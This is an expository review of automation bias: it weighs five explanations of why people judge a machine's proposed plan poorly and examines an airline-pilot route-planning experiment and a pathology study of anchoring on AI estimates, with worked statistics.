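# Why people judge a machine's plan less well once they have seen it: anchoring, search, satisficing, responsibility and effort

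## The effect and its five proposed explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search and thought. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1990s for errors they saw among pilots in simulated flights, and researchers have since reported it among radiologists, physicians and ordinary chatbot users. Much of the early work concerned devices that raise alarms, but other machines show a complete answer or course of action before the person has formed their own. This initial plan, or proposal, might be a diagnosis, a flight route, or the list of steps that an AI agent (a language model that acts through other software) will carry out if its user approves. People who see such a plan first often consider fewer alternatives and miss faults they would otherwise catch. Experiments on the problem go back at least to 1994, when airline pilots planned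 flights with a computer that proposed routes.

A recent trial gives an idea of the size of the effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).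 The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so part of the gap may be help that the second group failed to get. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included an unaided group. Its 1,372 participants solved puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer, and hidden instructions made the AI assistant either right or wrong. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than the unaided group's when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Expertise weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions they believed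 came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

### Automation bias and overreliance

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, described the pilots as habitually using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). They distinguished commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice from a machine, from omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. A physician who adopts a false diagnosis from ChatGPT makes a commission error, and one who overlooks a drug interaction because the recommendation left it out makes an omission error. A plan can lead to both if it contains a bad step and lacks a necessary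 one.

Many researchers call all of this overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the word for accepting incorrect advice, and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance refers to an action, as distinct from a feeling or an attitude such as trust. The term therefore describes a physician's acceptance of a wrong diagnosis but does not explain it.

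Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, think the word also does some harm, because it suggests that operators are complacent and need training. Their evidence came from breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a specialist decides whether to recall the patient. Some specialists did worse with the software even though they reported mistrusting it. Some overlooked cancers that the software had marked correctly, apparently because many false marks surrounded the true one. Alberdi and colleagues list three ways a specialist might miss a cancer: searching the image less thoroughly, treating the absence of a mark as evidence of health, or demanding stronger signs than usual before recalling a patient whose image has no marks. The records don't show which of these led to a missed cancer, and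 a remedy for one may not work for another.

Nor is following a good plan an error. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, point out that deferring to good advice is rational, and that a drop in independent judgment may then be no more than an efficient division of labour. For a choice between two answers, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, write the accuracy of the person and the machine together as a sum:

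accuracy = P(agree | machine right) × P(machine right) + [1 − P(agree | machine wrong)] × P(machine wrong)

If a machine is right nine times in ten, someone who accepts all its proposals is right 90% of the time. Someone who rejects half of the bad proposals, but also one in twenty of the good ones, is right 90.5% of the time. Their vigilance adds only half a percentage point, though that may still be worth having if a bad plan crashes an aircraft. The psychological question is what people do when the plan is poor. Experimenters therefore plant errors, so their results do not show whether people would be better off without the machine.

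### The five explanations

Anchoring occurs when a value or option seen earlier pulls a person's judgment towards it more than the evidence it provides justifies. An accurate machine's estimate should move people's judgments, and statisticians can calculate by how much. In the best-known account, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974, a person starts from the figure they have seen, adjusts it as contrary considerations come to mind, and stops at the first figure that seems plausible. Because they start from the machine's figure, they stop too close to it, which is called insufficient adjustment. In a rival account, the figure brings to mind facts that fit it, and the person judges from those facts without adjusting.

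Narrowed information search means that people who have seen a plan look at less evidence, or mainly at evidence bearing on the plan. They take their idea of the problem from the plan, open the records relevant to it, find what they expected, and leave the others closed. They may reason correctly from what they read and still miss the fact that would have ruled out the plan. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people answering medical questions with AI access checked facts significantly less and did worse.

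Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term, means taking the first option that meets a minimum standard instead of looking for the best one. The person decides that the machine's plan is acceptable and so never asks what else could be done. Without the plan, they would have had to produce at least one option, and might have produced several.

Felt responsibility is the degree to which a person sees the outcome as their own doing. Someone who reads a finished plan may come to see the decision as partly the machine's, or its maker's, and their own part as only approving it. They would then feel less responsible for a mistake and have less reason to look for one. Psychologists have found the same pattern in groups, where people often work less hard than they do alone. Alberdi and colleagues note that this loss of effort does not require trust in the tool, and that its mere presence may be enough. Accountability,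 by contrast, is an obligation to explain and justify a decision to someone else. An employer can impose it, but the employee may still not feel responsible.

Effort conservation is checking less because the effort seems greater than the likely benefit. The person guesses how likely the plan is to be wrong and how much work it would take to find out, then accepts the plan if the work seems too much. Take a reviewer who believes that one plan in twenty is bad, expects to catch half of the bad ones, and would lose $200 by approving one. Checking is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $200, or $5. If the attention it requires is worth $10, accepting the plan unread is sensible. When accepting it is a mistake, the guesses are wrong, as they would be if one plan in four were bad. Some operators knowingly rely on an unreliable aid because they need their attention for other work.

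Satisficing ends the search for other options, while narrowed search limits the evidence people gather about the options they consider. People often confuse the two because both involve stopping early. A dispatcher who receives a proposed flight route satisfices if she reads every weather report along it, finds it safe and approves it without thinking of another route. Her search is narrowed if she compares the route with two others but reads only the forecasts that the computer put on the screen. An experimenter can distinguish the two by counting the options people consider and the items of information they open, but not by recording only their final decisions.

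The other boundaries between the explanations are less clear. Rastogi and colleagues attribute insufficient adjustment to satisficing, in which people stop at a plausible estimate, and attribute satisficing to limited time and mental capacity. On that view, anchoring is partly a way of saving effort. The five explanations are therefore better thought of as five places where a decision can go wrong, and the same person may go wrong at several of them.

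### What each explanation predicts

If the five explanations are distinct, they should imply different remedies. The table shows whether, under each explanation, each of six changes should reduce the harm from a poor plan. The entries follow from the definitions of the explanations, not from experiments.

| Explanation | Pay for accuracy | More time | Own answer first | Several plans | Easier checking | Accountability |
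|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A little | Yes, if people adjust; no, if the figure only brings fitting facts to mind | Yes | Partly, if the plans differ | A little | A little |
| Narrowed search | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the plans point to different evidence | Yes, if contrary evidence comes into view | Partly |
| Satisficing | Yes | A little | Partly | Yes | A little | Yes |
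| Low felt responsibility | Partly | No | Yes | A little | No | Yes, if people come to feel responsible |
| Effort conservation | Yes | Yes, if time is the main cost of checking | Yes, while the rule holds | No; more to read | Yes | Yes |

More time does little for satisficers, who stop once they are content with a plan, unless hurry had lowered their standard. Making plans easier to check also does little for them, because it may expose a plan that falls below their standard but does not produce a better one. Pay might restore some sense of responsibility, since it is hard to blame a machine for a loss from one's own pocket.

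The column for deciding first barely helps distinguish the five explanations, because all of them predict at least some improvement. Pay and accountability have a similar problem, since satisficing and effort conservation make the same predictions for both. Two other experiments could separate those two explanations. Making plans easier to check should help people who are saving effort but hardly affect satisficers, and offering several ready-made plans should do the reverse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer more as an AI output becomes harder to corroborate, which is what effort conservation predicts. Narrowed search predicts it too, because people tend not to read evidence that is hard to reach.

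An experiment that varied decision time produced a result that fits more than one explanation. Rastogi and colleagues had 47 people predict, from ten facts about a student and an AI's verdict, whether the student would pass a course. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and in 8 of the 36 test cases they reversed a correct verdict. Each case lasted a fixed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. Disagreement with the reversed verdicts rose from 48% at 10 seconds to 67% at 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues take this as support for insufficient adjustment, and the result is consistent with it. But participants could not move on until the time ran out, so answering quickly saved no time, and people who conserve effort would also have checked more when given longer. The extra seconds also let them read more of the ten facts. And since nobody in the test did the task without the AI's verdict,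 more time may simply have improved predictions.

The difficulty shows up in the arithmetic as well. Rastogi and colleagues model a judgment as a product of odds, in which the evidence, the machine's verdict and the person's prior belief each carry an exponent:

final odds = (odds from evidence)^α × (odds from machine)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A perfect reasoner has all three exponents equal to 1, and anchoring means that β is greater than 1. Suppose the prior odds are even, the evidence favours "fail" by three to one, and the machine's verdict of "pass" should count as two-to-one evidence for "pass". The correct odds for "pass" are 1/3 × 2, or two to three, so the person should answer "fail". With β = 2 the odds become 1/3 × 4, or four to three, and the person wrongly answers "pass". The person also answers "pass" if β is 1 but they give the evidence only half its proper weight (α = 1/2), as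 might happen after a narrow search, because the odds are then about 1.15 to one. An experimenter who records only how often people agree with the machine cannot tell these two errors apart.

Paying people for accuracy similarly fails to settle which explanation is right. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which the language model they used nearly always got wrong. In one of their experiments, with 812 participants, some people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and could say "I don't know" without penalty. Among those with access to the AI, pay raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17% and reduced the number of questions on which they consulted it from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six. People without the AI got 28% right unpaid and 33% paid. Pay therefore recovered only part of the loss.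 Satisficing and effort conservation explain that part equally well. The rest may have a cause that money doesn't affect, or ten cents may be too little. Shaw and Nave also paid for each correct answer, and added feedback, but a faulty assistant still lowered accuracy.

A remedy that fails is no easier to interpret. Alberdi and colleagues describe a designer who tries to keep users' searches thorough by making them record a provisional decision before they see the computer's output. The extra step may put users under more time pressure, which shortens their searches again. Or it may keep the searches thorough and still prevent few errors, because most of the errors came from users who searched thoroughly and then set their decision threshold too high.

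## Pilots shown a computer's route first

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer that could help them plan a route around bad weather. The pilots' final decisions alone can't separate the five explanations, but the researchers also recorded which routes each pilot worked out and which weather displays he opened. They had the pilots think aloud as they planned, and used these remarks to reconstruct how each had reached his decision.

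The pilots were all men, volunteers from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer NASA report on the same pilots by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, gives the range as 1,200 to 28,000 hours. A pilot's performance had no apparent relation to his experience with flying or with computers.

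### The three designs

Crews seldom fly exactly the route they planned before take-off. A storm, heavy traffic or a sick passenger may require a new one, and whoever plans it has to weigh safety, fuel, time and the passengers' comfort. In the experiment, the pilots planned new routes using two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the current weather, a forecast for one hour ahead, and the jet routes, which are fixed airways joining navigational points called waypoints. The other compared up to four routes by arrival time, remaining fuel and distance.

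Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the system. Pilots in the sketching group drew routes by clicking on waypoints, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and timings. Pilots in the asking group could also sketch routes, or they could set the most turbulence and precipitation they would accept and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits. The automatic group had both tools, and at the start of each case the computer also showed them a route that avoided all the forecast turbulence and precipitation. A researcher told this group that they could accept the computer's route, keep the original one or develop their own.

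After about an hour and a half of training, every pilot worked the same four cases in the same order. Layton and colleagues expected the automatic group to work out fewer alternatives than the sketching group and to think less about whether a forecast might be wrong.

### Drawing a route leg by leg

In the first case, the flight was five minutes out of the Portland area, bound for Northbrook, near Chicago, and a solid line of thunderstorms lay across its path. The storms reached 37,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. All 30 pilots decided to go round the northern end. Nine of the ten pilots in both the asking group and the automatic group took the computer's northern route, which saved fuel by passing close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketchers took that route, and six chose a northern one that kept farther away. Four sketchers also worked out a route round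 the southern end before deciding, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

Layton and colleagues trace the difference in the final routes to a single waypoint in South Dakota. From there a pilot could either continue east, staying well north of the storm, or begin to turn south towards Northbrook. A pilot sketching his own route had to choose one of these legs, so he enlarged that part of the map and saw that the shorter leg ran close to the storm's forecast position. Several pilots then began to wonder about the forecast. One considered what would happen "if the system moved further north and the thunderstorms started to pop up". After thinking about this, they took the longer leg.

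The computer had already made this choice for the pilots who were given a route. It treated the forecast as certain, so it did not penalize a leg that only just cleared the predicted storm. Eighteen of the 20 looked at the finished route on the national map, often without displaying the airways, and concluded that it was fine. One pilot in the asking group requested a route, checked that it was shorter than the original and left plenty of fuel, and selected it.

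Layton and colleagues came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They hadn't predicted that sketchers would stay farther from the storm, and they remark that they had overlooked the uncertainty of the weather when designing the case, just as the automatic group did. Nobody tested the explanation directly by varying only the map's scale. But it explains why the sketchers' caution appeared at that waypoint, and it is more specific than "overreliance", a word Layton and colleagues consider too shallow to guide a designer. Nobody chose a bad route in this case, since all the northern routes were reasonable.

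Drawing by hand also had drawbacks. Two sketchers left the original route at a later waypoint than they should have, which wasted some fuel. The drawback was larger in the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, where a pilot could pass the storm on either side. The southern part of the storm looked smaller, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. All ten pilots in the automatic group and nine of ten in the asking group went north. Four of the ten sketchers went south, on routes that burned about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer.

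Three of the sketchers never opened the display of winds. That can't fully explain why four of them went south, because eight of the ten sketchers worked out routes on both sides, so at least two of those four must have had a northern route to compare. The asking group used the display even less. Only three of its members opened it, so at least six must have taken the faster route without checking the winds. The computer had looked only for the shortest route within the pilot's limits, and that route happened to lie on the side with the tailwinds.

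### A poor route from the computer

Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that the computer gave bad advice. The flight had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio, and real weather data showed thunderstorms scattered across much of the way, some rising to 43,000 feet. With its default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer proposed an eastern route that ran between two large, severe storms and very close to where another intense storm was forecast. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and these two could have grown together with the aircraft between them. If a pilot relaxed the limits to light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer proposed a better route to the west.

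One of the ten sketchers chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten in the asking group and four of the ten in the automatic group. Engineers call a system brittle when it works well in the situations its designers foresaw but fails badly in others. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person, but that did not stop four people in the automatic group from choosing the eastern route.

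Most pilots in the automatic group considered other routes before deciding. Nine of the ten examined routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the asking group. One pilot in the automatic group, whom Layton and colleagues call A9, considered an alternative and still ended up with the wrong plan. He compared the computer's eastern route with the original one before looking at the weather. He then checked the weather and sketched a western route by way of Amarillo and Roswell. The display showed a forecast of moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of that route, so he rejected it. He had no other alternative in mind and accepted the computer's route. In the interview afterwards, he said he would prefer the western one.

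Several others in the automatic group similarly dropped the western route over a single fault, then fell back on the eastern one without examining it as hard. They gave no sign of having considered what would happen on the eastern route if the forecast were wrong. A pilot could also work around the western route's fault. One pilot in the asking group found moderate turbulence on his own western route, raised the altitude of the affected leg to avoid it, and later chose that route.

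Rejecting an option on one criterion at a time is a strategy that the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972 under the name elimination by aspects. The chooser picks an aspect, such as smooth air, and discards every option that lacks it, then picks another aspect and does the same, until one option is left. In Tversky's model the order of the aspects is a matter of chance, but an important aspect is more likely to come up early. For two options x and y the model gives:

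P(x over y) = U(x) / [U(x) + U(y)]

Here U(x) is the total weight of the aspects that x has and y lacks, and U(y) is the total weight of those that y has and x lacks. Suppose a pilot gives a weight of 4 to distance from severe storms, which only the western route offers, and a weight of 1 to smooth air, which only the eastern route offers. If he added up the weights, he would always choose the western route, but under elimination by aspects he chooses the eastern route one time in five, when smooth air comes to mind first.

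People also use elimination by aspects without a computer's advice. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route used it one leg at a time. From Pueblo, Colorado, he picked Amarillo over Tucumcari because it was farther from a storm, and from Amarillo he picked Wichita Falls. By then he was on the eastern route, and he never compared it as a whole with the western one. He had also been looking at the forecast for an hour ahead when he chose his direction, although the map of current weather had no storms south of Pueblo. Like A9, he said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Drawing leg by leg had made sketchers more careful in the first case, but here it led him to a worse route.

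The computer's route makes elimination more dangerous in two ways. First, a pilot in the automatic group who discards an alternative still has a complete route on the screen, whereas a sketcher who discards his only route has nothing to fly until he draws another. Two of the sketchers made six attempts each before they were content. Second, the pilots knew that the computer had searched for a route with no turbulence, and several of them rejected the western route because of turbulence. The computer's route was almost certain to pass that test, since the computer had selected it to do so. It is impossible to tell from the records whether the pilots took the criterion from the proposal or would have applied it anyway, though a sketcher and a member of the asking group also worried about the turbulence.

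### How strong the evidence is

The fourth case was a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans with a single storm near Dallas. The computer recommended a northern route, which was three minutes shorter and used about 2% less fuel than the southern one. But the storm was drifting north-east, and pilots ordinarily pass a storm on its upwind side. A third of the pilots chose the southern route, and Layton and colleagues regard either choice as defensible. The table gives the results for all four cases as numbers of pilots out of ten.

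| Case and route | Chose it: sketching | Chose it: asking | Chose it: automatic | Examined more than one direction: sketching | Examined more than one direction: asking | Examined more than one direction: automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: any northern route (the faster side) | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3: the computer's eastern route (poor) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
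| 4: a northern route (defensible) | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Smith and colleagues summarise the third case by writing that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. Suppose that the design made no difference, and that the five pilots in these two groups who took the eastern route would have taken it anyway. The chance that at least four of the five would land in the automatic group is then:

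[C(10,4) × C(10,1) + C(10,5)] / C(20,5) = (2,100 + 252) / 15,504 ≈ 0.15

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Including equally uneven results in the other direction doubles the probability to about 0.30, the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test. If the automatic suggestion had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur in nearly one experiment out of three. An experimenter would need more than 30 pilots in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 40% and 10%. Combining the asking group with the automatic group gives seven poor choices out of 20, compared with one out of ten, but lowers the p-value only to about 0.21.

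The evidence is much stronger in the first case, where the same test on nine pilots against two gives a p-value of about 0.005. So there is good evidence that a computer's route changes which route pilots choose, and how many alternatives they work out when the route looks sound. The evidence that it leads them to more bad decisions is weaker. Layton and colleagues write of a design that could "induce 40% of the pilots studied to select a poor flight plan". This overstates the effect, because one pilot in ten made the same choice without a computer's route.

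The computer's suggestions also prevented some harm. One sketcher in the third case went all the way round the eastern side of the storms and burned 24% more fuel than the western route required. The automatic group did better than the sketchers by 40 percentage points in the second case and worse by 30 in the third. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, automatic suggestions would do more good than harm as long as fewer than 57% of cases were like the third and the rest were like the second. But an eight-minute delay is much less serious than flying between two severe thunderstorms. If the second mistake is 100 times as bad, the suggestions do more good than harm only if cases like the third make up less than about 1.3% of the total, or one in 76. These are rough sums on small counts, and the figure of 100 is only an illustration. The result depends heavily on how often the computer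 is badly wrong, which four cases chosen by the researchers can't settle. Layton and colleagues reject the idea that designers should simply avoid automation to keep people involved, and suggest that the computer might instead display the best route on each side of a storm.

Because there were so few pilots, a repetition is useful. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and amend flights from the ground. They wanted to learn when the computer's suggestions influence a dispatcher's planning, for better or worse, and how the dispatcher's thinking changes. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, considered the dispatchers and the 30 pilots together. They concluded that a recommendation seen early in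 a person's own work on a problem can significantly affect how that person assesses the situation and evaluates the alternatives, and that a poor recommendation can strongly influence the person towards a poor decision.

The dispatchers' results make it less likely that the effect comes from something specific to pilots, such as a habit of trusting cockpit instruments. They don't show that it extends to other tasks, because the dispatchers used the same planning system. The two groups total 57 people, or about 19 for each design, which is still a small sample for a difference of the size seen in the third case.

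### The pilots' records and the five explanations

All five explanations predict the gap between the sketching and automatic groups, so the gap is not evidence for one over another. The records of how the pilots worked are more useful.

Satisficing fits the first case well. Pilots given the computer's route checked that it cleared the storm and saved fuel, and then stopped. In the third case, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group examined a second direction. That count may slightly overstate their search. If Layton and colleagues counted the computer's route as one of the directions, these pilots had to produce only one more, while pilots who sketched their own routes had to draw two. Even so, a satisficer who already has an acceptable plan has no reason to produce another. If satisficing played a part in the third case, it came later, when the western route had failed on turbulence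 and several pilots went back to a plan that met the one standard they had applied, without looking for a third option.

Effort conservation also accounts for only some of the results. It explains why few pilots drew routes in the first case, when the computer had supplied a good one, but not why the automatic group examined more directions than anyone else in the third. It also implies that people will consider more alternatives when doing so takes little effort. The asking group could have had a western route by relaxing the limits and letting the computer do the rest, yet only three of its ten members examined more than one direction. A weaker version is still possible, in which pilots who already had a finished route thought another attempt was hardly worth the trouble. Layton and colleagues didn't test that. The pilots received the same pay for their three hours whatever they chose,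 and the published results don't include how long each one worked on a case.

Layton and colleagues measured information search by counting, for each case, how many pilots opened each of four displays: weather fronts, radar, winds and jet routes. In the first case the only clear difference was that all ten sketchers opened the jet routes, compared with five pilots in the automatic group. In the third case, where the computer's route was dangerous, sketchers opened an average of 3.5 of the four displays, the automatic group 3.2 and the asking group 2.4. None of the differences between groups in that case was statistically significant. The automatic group opened nearly as many displays as the sketchers and still made more poor choices, so opening fewer displays can't explain much of the difference in choices.

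But the counts are crude. A pilot who glanced at the radar map of the whole country scored the same as one who enlarged the stretch around a storm and studied it leg by leg. According to the think-aloud records, this was the difference between the groups in the first case. A narrower search, in the sense of reading the same evidence less closely, is still a good candidate explanation. It would also account for the third case, where the pilots in the automatic group applied the turbulence forecast to the western route but did not ask how far to trust the storm forecast along the eastern one. Confirming it would require a record of where on the map the pilots looked and for how long.

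The experiment provides almost no evidence on felt responsibility. Nobody asked the pilots whose decision it seemed to be. One pilot said that using the system was "like delegating responsibility", which is suggestive, but he meant it as praise and it is only one remark. The amount of work the automatic group did in the third case doesn't suggest that they had handed the decision over. The flights were also simulated, with no passengers at risk, so the pilots may have felt less responsible than they would in a cockpit.

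The experiment seems well suited to testing anchoring, since one group saw a route before doing anything else. The asking group could look at the weather and form an idea before requesting a route, and at least one pilot did. When the computer's northern route appeared in the first case, he said that it was about what he had in mind. If seeing a proposal first were the main cause, the automatic group should have followed the computer much more often than the asking group. In total, the automatic group went the computer's way 30 times out of 40, the asking group 26 times and the sketchers 14 times. Most of the gap is between pilots who could get a route from the computer and pilots who had to draw one, and much less of it depends on whether the route arrived unasked. The comparison is imperfect because some of the asking group requested a route almost at once, which put them in nearly the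 same position as the automatic group. Also, by the third case the automatic group had already seen two sound suggestions in a row, so any extra readiness to accept the next one may have been learned trust.

If people start from the machine's proposal and adjust too little, their final answer should fall somewhere between the proposal and the answer they would have reached alone. The pilots who took the eastern route in the third case accepted the computer's route unchanged, after considering one on the opposite side of the storms. The rival account of anchoring, in which the proposal brings to mind facts that fit it, fits the evidence better, because the automatic group said less about the uncertainty that counted against the proposal. It fits less well with A9, who preferred the western route as soon as the exercise was over. In any case, a choice among a handful of routes is a poor way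 to measure a pull towards a proposal. Measuring it requires judgments that can differ by degrees, and some way of calculating how far the proposal should have moved them.

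## Pathologists shown an AI estimate: anchoring

Someone estimating a percentage can move part of the way towards a machine's figure, whereas a pilot can't half accept a route. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how far pathologists, the specialists who examine tissue for disease, moved towards an AI's estimates, and concluded that the estimates had anchored them. Whether that follows depends on what counts as anchoring and how much weight the pathologists should have given the AI's estimates.

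### Two accounts of anchoring

The classic demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. The estimates therefore differed by 20 points, about 36% of the 55-point difference between the starting numbers. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so it should not have affected the estimates. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

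Tversky and Kahneman explained this as insufficient adjustment. People who start too low adjust upwards but stop near the bottom of the range of plausible values around the truth. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later narrowed the claim. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), they reported that people thinking aloud mentioned adjustment only when they had come up with the starting value themselves. For example, someone who doesn't know the freezing point of vodka might start from 0°C, knowing it is too high, and work downwards. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), they reported that uncertain values from an outside source, a category that includes an AI's estimate, did not set off this process.

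*Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) proposed the rival account, selective accessibility, for anchors that come from outside the person. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines a river that long and thinks of the distance from the north of the United States to the south. If the figure is 200 miles, picturing Louisiana is enough. Whatever came to mind is then easier to recall when the person estimates the river's length.

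Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students whether a landmark, such as the Brandenburg Gate, was taller or shorter than a high or a low figure. The students then estimated either its height or its width. When both questions concerned the same dimension, the high and low figures produced estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart. When the dimension changed, the gap shrank to 0.24. This rules out that people merely repeat a number they have just seen. It doesn't rule out that they start from the number and adjust it, because a height is a poor starting point for estimating a width.

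Other evidence hasn't separated the two accounts cleanly either. Simmons et al. (2010) concluded that people do adjust from numbers that others give them, but that the adjustment is hard to detect when people don't know which direction to adjust. They regard the two accounts as complementary. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) repeated a test that researchers had relied on to identify selective accessibility. They found no evidence for it in four experiments, or in a fifth that used another method, and they doubt that the test was sound. Attempts to replicate evidence for the adjustment account have also had problems. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat Epley and Gilovich's 2006 experiments, one that failed and one that had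 mixed results.

Anchoring is much better established than either explanation of it. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, found an average effect of about 0.83 standard deviations, which remained large after correction for publication bias. The effect is smaller, or absent, when the number is random. Some anchoring may therefore be a sensible guess that a number in a question is there for a reason. That guess is even more sensible when the number comes from a program built to estimate the quantity.

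### Estimating tumour cells with an AI

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are cancerous. If the percentage is too low, the test can miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Direct DNA sequencing requires about 25%. Pathologists usually estimate by eye and often disagree, partly because tumour cells can be much larger than the surrounding inflammatory cells, so they make up a larger share of the image than of the cell count.

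Rosbach and colleagues recruited 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician laboratory worker. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage in 20 images alone and, two weeks later, estimated the same images again with the AI's figure on the screen. The screen also showed the cells that the program had detected and some example images meant to explain its estimate. Participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The AI was a working program, so its mistakes were real. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

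The researchers then used a regression to express each final estimate as a weighted sum, with a constant that could differ from person to person:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

The coefficient of 0.44 is close to what psychologists call weight on advice, the share of the distance from a person's own estimate to the machine's that the final answer covers:

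weight on advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (machine's estimate − own estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI a weight of 0.5. The AI's coefficient was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. A related measure of reliance, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown (p = 0.017). That measure fell by 0.06 for each step up in experience, on a four-step scale from under five years to over 15.

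Seeing the AI's estimate reduced the pathologists' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, a pathologist moved from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 others, a pathologist moved with the AI from the wrong side to the correct one.

### How much weight the AI deserved

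Rosbach and colleagues treat the positive coefficient as evidence of anchoring. They compare it with earlier research on advice, in which a rational person would move about 50% of the way towards independent, well-meant advice and real people move about 30%. The coefficient exceeds 30%, but that is how far people usually move, not a standard for how far they should. By the 50% standard, the pathologists gave the AI slightly too little weight.

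Nor does the 50% rule hold in general. Suppose that the person's errors and the AI's errors are independent and average out to zero. If the final estimate gives the AI a weight w, the variance of its error (the average squared error) is:

(1 − w)² × own error variance + w² × AI error variance

This is smallest when:

w = own error variance / (own error variance + AI error variance)

If the AI and the person both typically err by 10 points, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.5. If the AI typically errs by 20 points and the person by 10, it is 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2. The table adds two cases and shows how much worse a fixed weight of 0.5 does in each. The errors are standard deviations, in percentage points.

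| Own error | AI error | Correlation of errors | Best weight on AI | Final error at best weight | Final error at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 10.0 | 13.2 |

With the poor AI in the second row, someone who averages their own estimate with the AI's does worse than they would alone. The last row matters for pathology because a person and a program that look at the same image may make the same mistake, for example when dense staining makes healthy cells look cancerous. Combining two estimates that share their errors helps less than combining two independent ones, and in this row the best policy is to ignore the AI.

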